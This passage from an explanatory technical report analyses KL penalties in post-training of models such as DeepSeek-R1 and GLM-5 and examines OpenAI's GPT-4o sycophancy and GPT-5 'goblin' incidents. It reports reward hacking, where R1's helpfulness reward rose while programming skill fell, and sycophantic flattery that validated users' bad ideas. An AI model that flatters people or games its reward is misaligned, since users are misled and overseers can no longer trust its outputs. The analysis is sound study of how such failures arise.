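Other developers have further trained and merged Gemma's released weights. *SEA-LION* (2025) describes a model for Southeast Asian languages built from the pretrained Gemma 2 9B. The developers instruction-tuned it in two stages, merged the result with Google's chat version of Gemma 2, and then trained it on preference data with SimPO, a method similar to DPO that uses no reference model. For the final release, they merged four models, including the versions from before and after SimPO and another team's Gemma 2 chat model.

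Researchers could not tell how well a particular KL penalty had worked by measuring the KL distance between this final model and the earlier models it was built from, even where they can obtain the weights. The last round of preference training had no reference model, and the merge that followed mixed in weights that had not gone through that round.

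## DeepSeek-R1 and V3.2: reported KL settings in multi-stage training

DeepSeek discloses much more about its KL penalty than Google does for Gemma. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the coefficient, the schedule for replacing the reference model, and the order of the training stages for R1, an open reasoning model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) adds that the best penalty strength varies by subject. If any production pipeline lets outsiders test a claim about a KL budget, it should be one of these.

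### Which runs used a coefficient of 0.001

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to the pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base, with no SFT. The training used the GRPO algorithm and rewards from fixed rules, which checked whether the answer to a math, coding or logic problem was correct and whether the model had put its reasoning between the required tags. R1 itself went through SFT twice, each time followed by reinforcement learning.

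| Run | Starting model | KL coefficient | Reference replaced by the latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | V3-Base | 0.001 | Every 400 steps |
| R1-Zero-Qwen-32B | A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model | 0.001 | Every 400 steps |
| R1, first reinforcement learning stage | First SFT model | 0.001 | Every 400 steps |
| R1, second reinforcement learning stage | Second SFT model | Not restated | Not restated |

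For the last of these runs, DeepSeek says only that it kept "most of the parameters" from the first stage and lowered the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.7.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, and its reference model was refreshed every 400 steps, so the penalty measured distance from V3-Base only during the first of 26 periods. DeepSeek explains that a model can move far from its initial reference over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference balances exploration with stable training. If each period converged, the β/k rule for refreshed references implies that 26 periods at β = 0.001 would allow as much change as one period at about 0.00004.

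The model's behavior changed a great deal. Its accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The word "wait" was almost absent from its reasoning early on and became common after step 8,000, by which time the reference had changed 20 times. (The researchers also doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, which may have contributed.)

R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese within a single answer. To reduce this in R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language and filtered mixed-language reasoning out of the SFT data. R1's more consistent language is therefore evidence about those two measures, but weak evidence about the KL penalty.

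### SFT and reinforcement learning in alternation

The researchers began R1's training by collecting solutions from R1-Zero, keeping the correct and readable ones, and having annotators and DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them in a conversational first-person style. They fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand of these examples and applied the first stage of reinforcement learning. They then sampled new solutions from the resulting model and kept about 600,000 correct ones. They added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks, some reused from DeepSeek-V3's SFT data. After fine-tuning on the combined set, they applied the second stage of reinforcement learning.

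The second SFT stage restarted from V3-Base. The earlier model influenced the later one only through its selected answers, as in Llama 3's rounds, so the KL distance from the first reinforcement learning stage does not carry over directly to the final model.

The second reinforcement learning stage lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used learned preference rewards only in the last 400. If DeepSeek still replaced the reference model every 400 steps, the reference for this phase was first the model from step 1,200 and then the one from step 1,600. In the part of R1's training that most resembles classic RLHF, the KL penalty would then have measured divergence from a model already well into reinforcement learning.

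Even the preference rewards differed from those in classic RLHF. The researchers used DeepSeek-V3 to compare pairs of answers for training the helpfulness reward model, and kept 66,000 pairs with clear preferences. They also kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length overall, to reduce bias toward long answers. If R1's final answers have little padding, this choice of data could be the reason.

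DeepSeek kept the preference phase short because longer training could lead to reward hacking. In one run, the model overoptimized the helpfulness reward, which kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. DeepSeek doesn't report a KL coefficient for that run, so the run isn't a test of the penalty. If the finished model shows little overoptimization, the 400-step limit on the preference phase explains that more directly than the KL coefficient of 0.001.

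DeepSeek also released six smaller models under the R1 name, made by supervised fine-tuning of Qwen and Llama models on the same 800,000 examples, with no KL term. One started from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, so some of its behavior could come from Meta's post-training. Someone who tests one of these models and reports the results as "R1" could mistake a supervised fine-tuned model for an RL-trained one, as people did with text-davinci-002.

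### Specialists and a mixed stage in V3.2

For V3.2, DeepSeek first trained a separate specialist model for each kind of task, all from the same pretrained checkpoint. The specialists covered writing, general question answering, mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agent tasks, agentic coding and agentic search. Each was trained with large-scale reinforcement learning and then generated training examples in its own field.

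DeepSeek trained a single model on these examples. It performed only slightly worse than the specialists, and further reinforcement learning closed the gap. This last stage covered reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences together, because training on them one after another can make a model forget earlier skills. Reasoning and agent tasks had rule-based rewards, along with a length penalty and a reward for consistent language. For general tasks, DeepSeek used a generative reward model, a language model that writes an assessment of each answer, with separate criteria for each prompt.

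DeepSeek reports that different domains benefited from different strengths of KL penalty, and that a weak penalty or none could give better results in mathematics. Its description of the algorithm doesn't list the strengths it used, so we don't know how strong the penalty was on the general prompts, where flattery would be most likely to appear.

An average KL distance would not fill this gap, because it would combine large changes on mathematics problems with small ones on requests for advice. The model also uses the same weights for both kinds of prompt, so training on mathematics without a KL penalty could change how it gives advice.

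As with Gemma 2's teacher, a writing specialist that had learned to flatter could pass that behavior on during SFT, before the KL penalty applied.

### What β multiplies in the code

Even when a report gives β, the coefficient can have different effects in different training code, partly because the code has to estimate KL from sampled tokens. For one token, let ρ be the reference model's probability divided by the trained model's. Two estimates are common:

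K1 = −log ρ

K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

K1 and K3 both average to the KL divergence over samples from the trained model. K1 is the log of the ratio between a token's probability under the trained model and its probability under the reference model, which can be negative for a single token. K3 is never negative and usually varies less. If training has doubled a token's probability, K1 is 0.69 and K3 is 0.19. If training has halved it, K1 is −0.69 and K3 is 0.31.

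Training code can subtract the KL estimate from the reward, as PPO usually does, or add it to the loss, as GRPO does. DeepSeek points out that a penalty in the reward adds up over the response, so it may discourage long reasoning.

The choice also affects the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the weights. An estimate can have the right average and still produce the wrong gradient. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) analyzed all four combinations and tested them by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with β between 0.05 and 1.

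| Estimate | Position | Average gradient | Result in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| K3 | Reward | Incorrect | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 | Loss | Correct for the opposite KL at each token | Stable |

With K1 in the loss, the penalty has no effect on average at any β and only adds noise, so a developer could report a coefficient of 1 for a run that in practice had no KL penalty.

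The poem example shows why K3 fails in the reward. Suppose training has cut the honest answer's probability from 90% to 0.1%. Then ρ is 900 and K3 is about 892, so the model gets a huge penalty whenever it gives the honest answer. This makes the answer even rarer, when a KL penalty should make it more likely again. K1 is −6.8 for the same answer, and subtracting this negative penalty raises the reward for giving it.

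R1's formula puts K3 in the loss. Shah and colleagues show that this configuration penalizes KL(π_ref‖π) at each token, with the two models in the opposite order from the usual penalty. If the model chooses its answer with a single token, the optimum is

π(y) = β·π_ref(y)/(λ − r(y))

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. For the poem, with a reward gap of 1 and a reference that flatters 10% of the time, the same β leads to these shares of flattery:

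| β | K1 in the reward | K3 in the loss | K1 in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12% | 12% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 59% | 100% |
| 0.05 | Over 99.9% | 96% | 100% |

K3 in the loss allows more flattery than the standard penalty at β = 0.5 and less at β = 0.05. The opposite KL grows without limit as the probability of the honest answer approaches zero, while the standard KL can't exceed 2.30 nats here.

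In the experiments, K1 in the reward produced more accurate models than K3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, Qwen's average relative improvement was about 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions outside the training subject. Llama's improvements were about 16% and 4%, respectively. Smaller coefficients gave better results in both stable configurations.

Shah and colleagues also tested asynchronous training, which large training runs often use to save time. In asynchronous training, the model learns from responses generated by slightly older versions of itself. Both stable configurations prevented the instability that appeared in this setting without a KL penalty. A penalty can therefore be useful even when the reward is an automatic check, but these experiments don't show how well it prevents a model from exploiting a learned preference reward.

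By V3.2, DeepSeek had changed its estimator. DeepSeek found that K3 in the loss could give very large weights to tokens that had become much rarer in the trained model than in the reference model. In the poem example, the honest answer would have a weight of 900 but appear in fewer than 2% of groups of 16 samples, so most groups would provide no correction and a few would provide a very large one. V3.2 multiplies K3 by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability at the time of sampling, which corrects the gradient.

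DeepSeek also changed the reward scale in its formulas. R1's version of GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of answers. If half of 16 answers are correct, the gap between a right and a wrong answer becomes about 2, and if only one is correct, it becomes about 4. V3.2 subtracts the average but doesn't divide, so a right answer is always worth 1 more than a wrong one. A KL coefficient of 0.001 would therefore have a different effective strength in V3.2 than in R1, where its strength varied with the difficulty of the question.

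### Reinforcement learning without a reference penalty

Some developers had dropped the KL penalty by 2026. *GLM-5* (2026) describes separate reinforcement learning stages for reasoning, agent tasks and general conversation. The researchers removed the penalty from the reasoning stage "to accelerate RL improvement". The same section sets a parameter called β to 2, but this β limits the mismatch between the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them. Mistaking it for a KL coefficient would make GLM-5's penalty appear 2,000 times as strong as R1's.

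Even without a KL penalty, GRPO limits each update by clipping the training signal once a token's probability has changed by more than a set ratio. GLM-5's limits were 0.2 downward and 0.28 upward, so the objective gave no incentive to raise a token's probability more than 28% above its earlier value. In R1's first stage the limit was 10, which allowed an elevenfold increase. GLM-5's individual updates were therefore more restricted than R1's in this respect, although clipping does not cap the total distance a model moves over many updates.

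The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Washington also trained without a KL penalty in *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026), an open recipe for models that work through a computer's command line. Their runs often collapsed after 300 steps. They improved stability with more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer, more responses per prompt and more reliable test environments. They kept the checkpoint that scored highest on a small benchmark, so selection also shaped the final model.

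*CoTrace* (2026) ran the Tmax training code on far less data, with a KL coefficient of 0.01 to steady updates based on only a few hundred attempts. The same code can thus run with or without a penalty, depending on the size of the experiment.

Lambert also lists Kimi K3 among the recipes without a reference penalty. Because the developers of GLM-5, Tmax and Kimi K3 didn't use this penalty, the models' behavior, whether good or bad, is not evidence for or against it.

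### KL as the training target

DeepSeek's own pipeline changed again in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The specialists still go through reinforcement learning with GRPO, using settings "closely aligned" with earlier work. But on-policy distillation has replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage. The final model writes its own responses, and training moves its token probabilities toward those of more than ten specialist teachers by minimizing

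w₁·KL(π‖π₁) + w₂·KL(π‖π₂) + …

where π₁, π₂ and so on are the teachers and the weights w reflect their importance. In classic RLHF, the KL term holds the model near where it started while the reward pulls it away. Here the KL term does the pulling, toward models that reinforcement learning has already changed.

A small KL distance from a teacher therefore doesn't imply a small distance from an SFT model. If the teacher for writing feedback flatters 86% of the time, a student that copies it perfectly does too, and its KL from the teacher is zero. If a second teacher with equal weight flatters 10% of the time on the same prompt, the best compromise under this formula is 45%. DeepSeek intends the student to learn mainly from whichever teacher suits the task.

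Other recent pipelines end similarly. GLM-5's final stage uses the models from earlier stages as teachers to recover skills lost during training. *Motif 3* (2026) combines seven specialists without task rewards or a KL penalty toward a reference model. In *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), KL toward twelve teachers is the entire objective. DeepSeek's newest report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes SFT, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation with no new algorithms, and attributes essentially all the gains to better data and training environments.

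### When the reward is a checked answer

The usual argument for dropping the KL penalty is that an automatic check is harder to exploit than a learned reward. Writing style can't make a wrong math answer correct, for example. DeepSeek says it used rule-based rewards to train reasoning in R1 because it had found that learned reward models were vulnerable to hacking in large-scale training. If the reward is accurate, a model that moves far from the reference may simply have learned to solve more problems.

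The strength of the argument depends on the quality of the checks. Ivison and colleagues had a language model examine their automatically generated tasks. It judged that 76.4% had tests too weak to enforce the correct solution and that 10.9% revealed the answer in the starting files. The researchers repaired or discarded the faulty tasks. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on the repaired set scored 65.6% on the small benchmark, compared with 59.8% for one trained on the original set. They think the repairs helped because the model had fewer shortcuts to learn. Here, fixing the reward achieved what people might otherwise expect from a KL penalty.

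The argument is much weaker for learned preferences. No program can check whether feedback on a poem is honest and useful, so the developers rely on a model to score it, and that model may give higher scores to flattery or confident phrasing. R1's helpfulness reward rose as its programming performance fell, even though the researchers had balanced the lengths of the training answers. GLM-5's developers consider one kind of learned reward model easier to exploit than fixed rules or generative judges, so they combine all three for general conversation. Their stated reason for removing the KL term applies to the reasoning stage, and they don't discuss KL when they describe the general stage.

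Generative reward models may be more robust, but training can still exploit their judgments. For V4, DeepSeek stopped using conventional reward models and trained the model to judge responses as well as write them. The company reports robust scoring from few human annotations. But a model biased toward flattering answers could both write them and score them highly, and the reward can change as the model learns. The formula for the KL-penalized optimum assumes a fixed reward, so it would not describe this training even if we knew β.

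### Distance from which model?

For all its detail, DeepSeek's description of R1's training gives no KL distance that any stage reached. It also leaves a choice of starting points, and each would measure something different:

| Final R1 compared with | Changes included in the distance |
|---|---|
| V3-Base | The second SFT stage and all later reinforcement learning |
| The second SFT model | All 1,700 steps of the second reinforcement learning stage |
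| The model at step 1,300 | The 400 steps that included preference rewards |
| The model at step 1,600 | The last 100 steps |

If DeepSeek kept its schedule for replacing the reference, the last row would be the distance being penalized at the end of training. That distance could be tiny even if the model had become much more flattering since SFT. The third row would isolate the preference phase, but the model was still training on reasoning problems during that phase.

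The weights of V3-Base and R1 are public, so researchers can estimate the distance between the two models. As with text-davinci-002 and its base model, the estimate would reflect every training stage, including SFT on 800,000 examples. A large value would therefore not show that the KL penalty had failed to limit the effect of the preference rewards.

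## OpenAI's reports on sycophancy in 2025 and creature metaphors in 2026

DeepSeek has published many of its KL settings and its models' weights. OpenAI publishes neither for the models behind ChatGPT, but it has twice traced an unwanted behavior in them to training and published its findings. In April 2025, GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, began flattering users and endorsing bad ideas after an update. From November 2025, several GPT-5 models kept mentioning goblins. OpenAI's accounts of the two incidents are the best public evidence linking a deployed assistant's behavior to its training.

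### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company had noticed the problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce it quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

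The same weights could therefore have produced different behavior in a conversation on Saturday and one early on Monday. A KL penalty applied during training does not limit how developers later change the system prompt.

The update combined several changes. In the year after GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. For each one, the company ran new post-training, often tested many small adjustments separately, and combined them into one model. Post-training consisted of SFT on responses written by people or existing models, followed by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users liked the answers.

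The April update changed how the model used feedback from users, changed its memory of earlier conversations, and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to sycophancy when combined with the others. The company singled out a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believed the changes together had weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check". Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

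The May report describes the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward signal introduced in this update. But OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published three days earlier, mentions such feedback as a regular part of training and attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Both accounts are consistent with a change in the reward, though it is unclear from them whether OpenAI added a signal or gave an existing one more weight.

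Neither account gives a KL coefficient, a reference model or a KL distance, or says whether training included a KL penalty at all.

### Why the tests favored the sycophantic version

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new model looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. The release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users.

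*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* report, adds that engineers had made many versions of the update with slightly different recipes. They picked the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety and tested those on users. Users preferred the responses of a version called HH and were more likely to return to it each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate people and keep them talking.

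As with the selection of the final InstructGPT models, choosing the version that people liked best could have favored flattery even if every candidate had stayed within a tight KL limit.

Controlled experiments suggest that people prefer assistants that validate them. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on assistants' habits, cites a study of 11 models and 2,405 participants. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Validating advice made participants surer that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict, yet they preferred and trusted the assistants that gave it.

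### When a reward increases agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* explains how a preference like this gets into a model. The formula for the change in agreement given earlier is a special case of a more general result. Let g(y) measure any property of a response, such as whether it agrees with the user's mistake. At the optimum of the KL-penalized objective, the average of g changes by

Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

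where the covariance is over the reference model's responses. Agreement therefore increases exactly when agreeing responses tend to have larger values of exp(r/β) than correcting ones. When β is large compared with the rewards, the change is approximately Cov(g, r)/β.

Shapira and colleagues then ask which human preferences produce a reward that favors agreement. They compare every agreeing response with every correcting one and average the log odds that raters prefer the agreeing response. If the reward model can represent the raters' preferences exactly, agreeing responses earn a higher average reward than correcting ones when the average log odds are positive.

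Light optimization can make an assistant less sycophantic even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose 95% of agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 5% are so bad that they win only once in 10,000 comparisons. Raters choose agreement in 57% of all comparisons, but the average log odds of choosing it are about −0.08. The reward model would then score corrections slightly higher on average, so light optimization would shift the assistant toward them.

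Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that raters may favor agreement because it seems supportive or because they share the mistaken belief in the prompt. The second cause should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. ChatGPT users who click thumbs-up are judging answers to their own questions, while contractors usually rate answers to other people's. Shapira and colleagues did not test this conjecture, but it gives a specific reason to expect more sycophancy from thumbs data than from contractors' comparisons.

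Their experiments used three public reward models with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. All three gave agreement a higher score on a similar share of prompts, so a larger model did not solve the problem. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged a previous answer than when the user suggested a wrong one. In a separate comparison, a Llama 3 model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the SFT version it started from.

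One weakness is that the researchers used different system prompts to produce the two groups of responses, instructing the model to support the user in one and to be accurate in the other. The agreeing answers may also have sounded warmer or more confident, so the reward models could have been scoring tone as well as agreement.

### Correcting the reward

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every response that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents training from increasing agreement is

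λ = β·log(m₁/m₀)

or zero if m₁ is no larger than m₀. As before, m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) among agreeing and correcting responses. The researchers prove that, of all the models that agree no more often than the reference does, this penalty produces the one closest in KL divergence to the model that ordinary RLHF would have produced.

In the poem example with a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.5, m₁ is e² and m₀ is 1, so λ is 1. The penalty cancels the reward for flattery, and the share of flattering responses returns from 45% to the reference model's 10%. The correction doesn't lower the share further because it only prevents an increase.

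Calculating a penalty for each prompt would be impractical, so the paper also derives a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. Either version needs a reliable way to detect agreement during training, but agreement can be subtle, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's errors. The researchers did not train a model with their correction, although they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling.

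OpenAI later used a related approach for GPT-5. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic responses were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the new reward. The card does show that OpenAI chose to address sycophancy through the reward, and it doesn't mention a change to a KL penalty.

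### A changed reward or a looser KL limit

The poem example shows how a change in reward could have produced the GPT-4o incident while the KL settings stayed the same. Suppose the primary signal scores honesty 1 point above flattery, while user feedback scores flattery 2 points above honesty. The developers take a weighted average of the two, keep β at 0.5, and measure KL from a reference model that flatters 10% of the time.

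| Weight on user feedback | Reward gap in favor of flattery | Flattery share | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1.5% | 0.06 nats |
| One third | 0 | 10% | 0 |
| One half | 0.5 | 23% | 0.07 nats |
| Two thirds | 1 | 45% | 0.41 nats |

Moving from no user feedback to an equal mix makes flattery about 16 times as common. The two models have nearly the same KL distance, because one moved toward honesty about as far as the other moved toward flattery. A developer who tracked only KL would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

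If the primary signal was holding sycophancy in check, the overall reward favored honesty, and a looser KL limit would instead have made the model more honest. In the first row of the table, halving β cuts flattery from 1.5% to 0.2%. A looser limit would generally increase flattery only if the reward already favored it, at least among the highest-scoring responses.

It may have done so on some prompts. OpenAI described the version it restored as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, called GG and released in late March, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. If the reward already favored flattery in March, a smaller KL coefficient, a longer training run or a higher learning rate could have made the April version worse.

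Adding a reward signal can also loosen the KL limit even if β stays the same, because only the ratio r/β matters. If the developers in the example had summed the two signals instead of averaging them, the effect would have been the same as halving β: the reward gap would have been 1 instead of 0.5, and flattery would have reached 45% instead of 23%.

A changed reward is therefore the best-supported explanation. OpenAI identified a reward change that should have the observed effect, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams examining HH concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. A looser KL limit may have contributed, but there is no evidence that it did.

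### Sycophancy from earlier stages

The flattery in GG could also have come from a stage before reinforcement learning. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) looked for the origin of a related behavior in 741 checkpoints from 30 open model lineages, each running from a pretrained model to a released one. They showed each checkpoint a short moral scenario and a verdict, such as "wrong" or "acceptable", that the assistant had supposedly already given. The user then either stated the opposite opinion or made a neutral remark, and they measured how much more often the model abandoned the verdict after the opinion than after the neutral remark.

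In most lineages this yielding was present before post-training. In OLMo 3 7B it rose sharply, from 0.24 to 0.59, within 2,000 steps of the developers adding data containing instructions late in pretraining. (A value of 0.59 means the opposing opinion raised the probability of switching by 59 percentage points more than the neutral remark did.) In Apertus 8B it rose mainly at SFT, from 0.10 to 0.27. Across 29 lineages, the typical change between the pretrained and released models was only 0.11, in either direction.

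Post-training had a larger effect on which questions a model yielded on. Huang and Cai tested how well the SFT and DPO versions of OLMo 3 7B Instruct predicted where the released model would yield, using a scale where 1 means perfect prediction of the remaining differences between questions. The SFT version scored 0.53 and the DPO version scored 0.92. Models trained from the same base by a different route predicted this much less well. Two assistants with the same average sycophancy score can therefore be sycophantic on different questions.

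These tests measure yielding to a stated opinion, a narrower behavior than the flattery people saw in GPT-4o. OpenAI's models may also have developed differently. But the results weaken the assumption that a sycophantic assistant must have learned the behavior during RLHF.

### Goblins in GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

The second incident is a clearer example of a habit passing from one model to another. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was too familiar in conversation, and the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include both words in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company did not find this especially alarming.

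A change like this would barely show up in a KL measurement. If the earlier model had mentioned goblins in one response out of 10,000, a 175% increase would add only about 0.0001 nats to the average KL.

The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4. OpenAI found that it was concentrated among users who had selected "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's personalities. The Nerdy system prompt instructed the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so responses with Nerdy mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as responses without it.

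The prompt explained some of this difference, but the increase from one model to the next suggested that training was involved. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other responses to the same tasks. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the responses with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. If those words had not affected the reward, the figure should have been closer to half. However, the report doesn't give the size of the difference in reward, and the responses with creature words may also have been more playful in other ways.

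### How the habit spread to other prompts

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. During training, it tracked mentions of the creatures with and without that prompt, and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, though from a much lower level without the prompt.

The formula for the KL-penalized optimum treats every prompt separately, so a reward given only with the Nerdy prompt should change nothing under other prompts. But a real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a habit rewarded under one prompt can spread to others.

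Other work suggests that this is common. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) found that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios also improved behavior outside the areas used in training. Simulations in *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* suggest another possible mechanism. When two ways of completing a task earn the same reward, training can strengthen whichever one the model already favored. A model that slightly favored mentioning goblins before reinforcement learning might therefore mention them more often afterward, even where no reward encouraged it.

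A KL penalty would discourage such side effects only slightly, because a few extra goblins add so little divergence.

### From model outputs to SFT data

The habit could also spread through training data. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favors a playful style and some of the rewarded responses contain a creature metaphor. The metaphor becomes more common in the model's responses, and the developers use some of those responses for SFT. This makes the next model more likely to use the metaphor. The highly rated samples used in FeedME could have passed on habits in the same way.

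When OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

Once a habit is in the SFT data, a KL penalty measured from the SFT model helps preserve it. In a made-up example, the first SFT model uses a creature metaphor in 0.1% of its answers. Reinforcement learning adds 1 point of reward for the metaphor, with β = 0.5, and each later SFT model copies the previous model's responses exactly. The developers remove the reward before the third round.

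| Round | Reward for the metaphor | Share after SFT | Share after reinforcement learning | KL from that round's SFT model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.008 nats |
| 2 | 1 | 0.7% | 5.2% | 0.058 nats |
| 3 | 0 | 5.2% | 5.2% | 0 |

The third model uses the metaphor 52 times as often as the first SFT model, even though its reinforcement learning did not reward the metaphor and its KL distance from its reference is zero. The mathematics is the same as for a refreshed reference, but here the habit passes through the data, so it can persist even if the developers switch to a different pretrained model.

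A strong KL penalty would also make the habit harder to remove. If the developers subtract 1 point for the metaphor in a fourth round, its share falls from 5.2% back to 0.7% with β = 0.5, but only to 4.3% with β = 5. Cleaning the SFT data avoids this problem because it changes the reference model.

OpenAI removed the reward signal that favored goblins and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. It had already retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, which reduced goblin mentions from GPT-5.4 Thinking without any retraining.

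These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, yet the model mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI left Nerdy conversations out of the comparison. This fits the explanation that the habit had entered the SFT data, but doesn't prove it, because OpenAI does not say in its report whether GPT-5.5's reinforcement learning still used the Nerdy reward.

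OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that GPT-5.5 should never mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request, as quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*. OpenAI also published a command for starting Codex without the instruction. Two people using the same GPT-5.5 weights could therefore disagree about whether OpenAI had fixed the habit.

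### How much the two investigations established

The goblin investigation supports a much stronger causal account than the one for GPT-4o because its key evidence came from the training process. OpenAI compared responses to the same tasks, found a particular reward that favored the creature words, tracked the habit during training under two conditions, and found examples of it in the data for a later model. For GPT-4o, OpenAI published only an early assessment of several changes that it had released together. It did not report training a version without the thumbs reward, or with only one of the other changes.

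Sycophancy was also harder to study than the creature metaphors. A program can count mentions of goblins, but judging sycophancy requires deciding what an honest answer would have been. Wu and colleagues make this distinction in their review, and add that even word counts need a suitable baseline, since a repeated word may be useful in context. The legitimate mentions of frogs are an example.

OpenAI does not report repeating the training without the Nerdy reward, which would be the most direct way to test whether the reward caused the increase in creature metaphors. The reward could have amplified an existing habit, and the company says the pattern may have started before GPT-5.1. In that case, the reward would still be an important cause of the increase, but the origin of the first goblin metaphors would remain unexplained.

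People outside OpenAI could have discovered much less. They could count creature words in ChatGPT's answers, and users did notice the pattern, but they had no access to the reward scores or the SFT data. Outsiders also may not know when a company has replaced a model. Wu and colleagues note that on September 25, 2026, the Chinese company Xiaomi replaced the model behind an existing API name with a version of its MiMo model designed to repeat itself less. A study that spanned that date could have mixed results from two models.

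Neither investigation measured the effect of a KL penalty. GPT-5.5's mentions of goblins could have arisen under a tight penalty that preserved a habit from the SFT data, a loose penalty that let the Nerdy reward strengthen that habit, or no KL penalty. Readers could tell these cases apart only if OpenAI reported how often the SFT model mentioned goblins before reinforcement learning and which reference model and KL coefficient, if any, it used.

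## What deployed behavior can show about a KL budget

OpenAI's accounts of the flattery and the goblins omit the settings needed to connect either behavior to a KL penalty, and most accounts of production models have similar gaps. To judge a KL budget, we need to know the reference model, the coefficient, the KL distance that training reached, the reward, and what the developers did to the model afterward. In the table below, "known" means the developers described the item, not that outsiders could reproduce it.

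| Case | Reference | Coefficient | KL reached | Reward | Later stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-model experiment | Known | Known, mostly 0 | Known | Known | None |
| InstructGPT in the paper | Known | 0.02 | Not given with the ratings | Known | Known |
| text-davinci-002 | None described | None described | Unknown | Partly known | Unknown |
| Llama 2-Chat | Ambiguous | 0.005 to 0.01 | Unknown | Known | Mostly known |
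| Llama 3 | Probably each round's SFT model | 0.1, for DPO | Unknown | Known | Mostly known |
| Gemma 3 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Partly known | Partly known |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Known for the first stage | 0.001 for the first stage | Unknown | Known | Mostly known |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Partly known | Partly known |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Partly known | Partly known |

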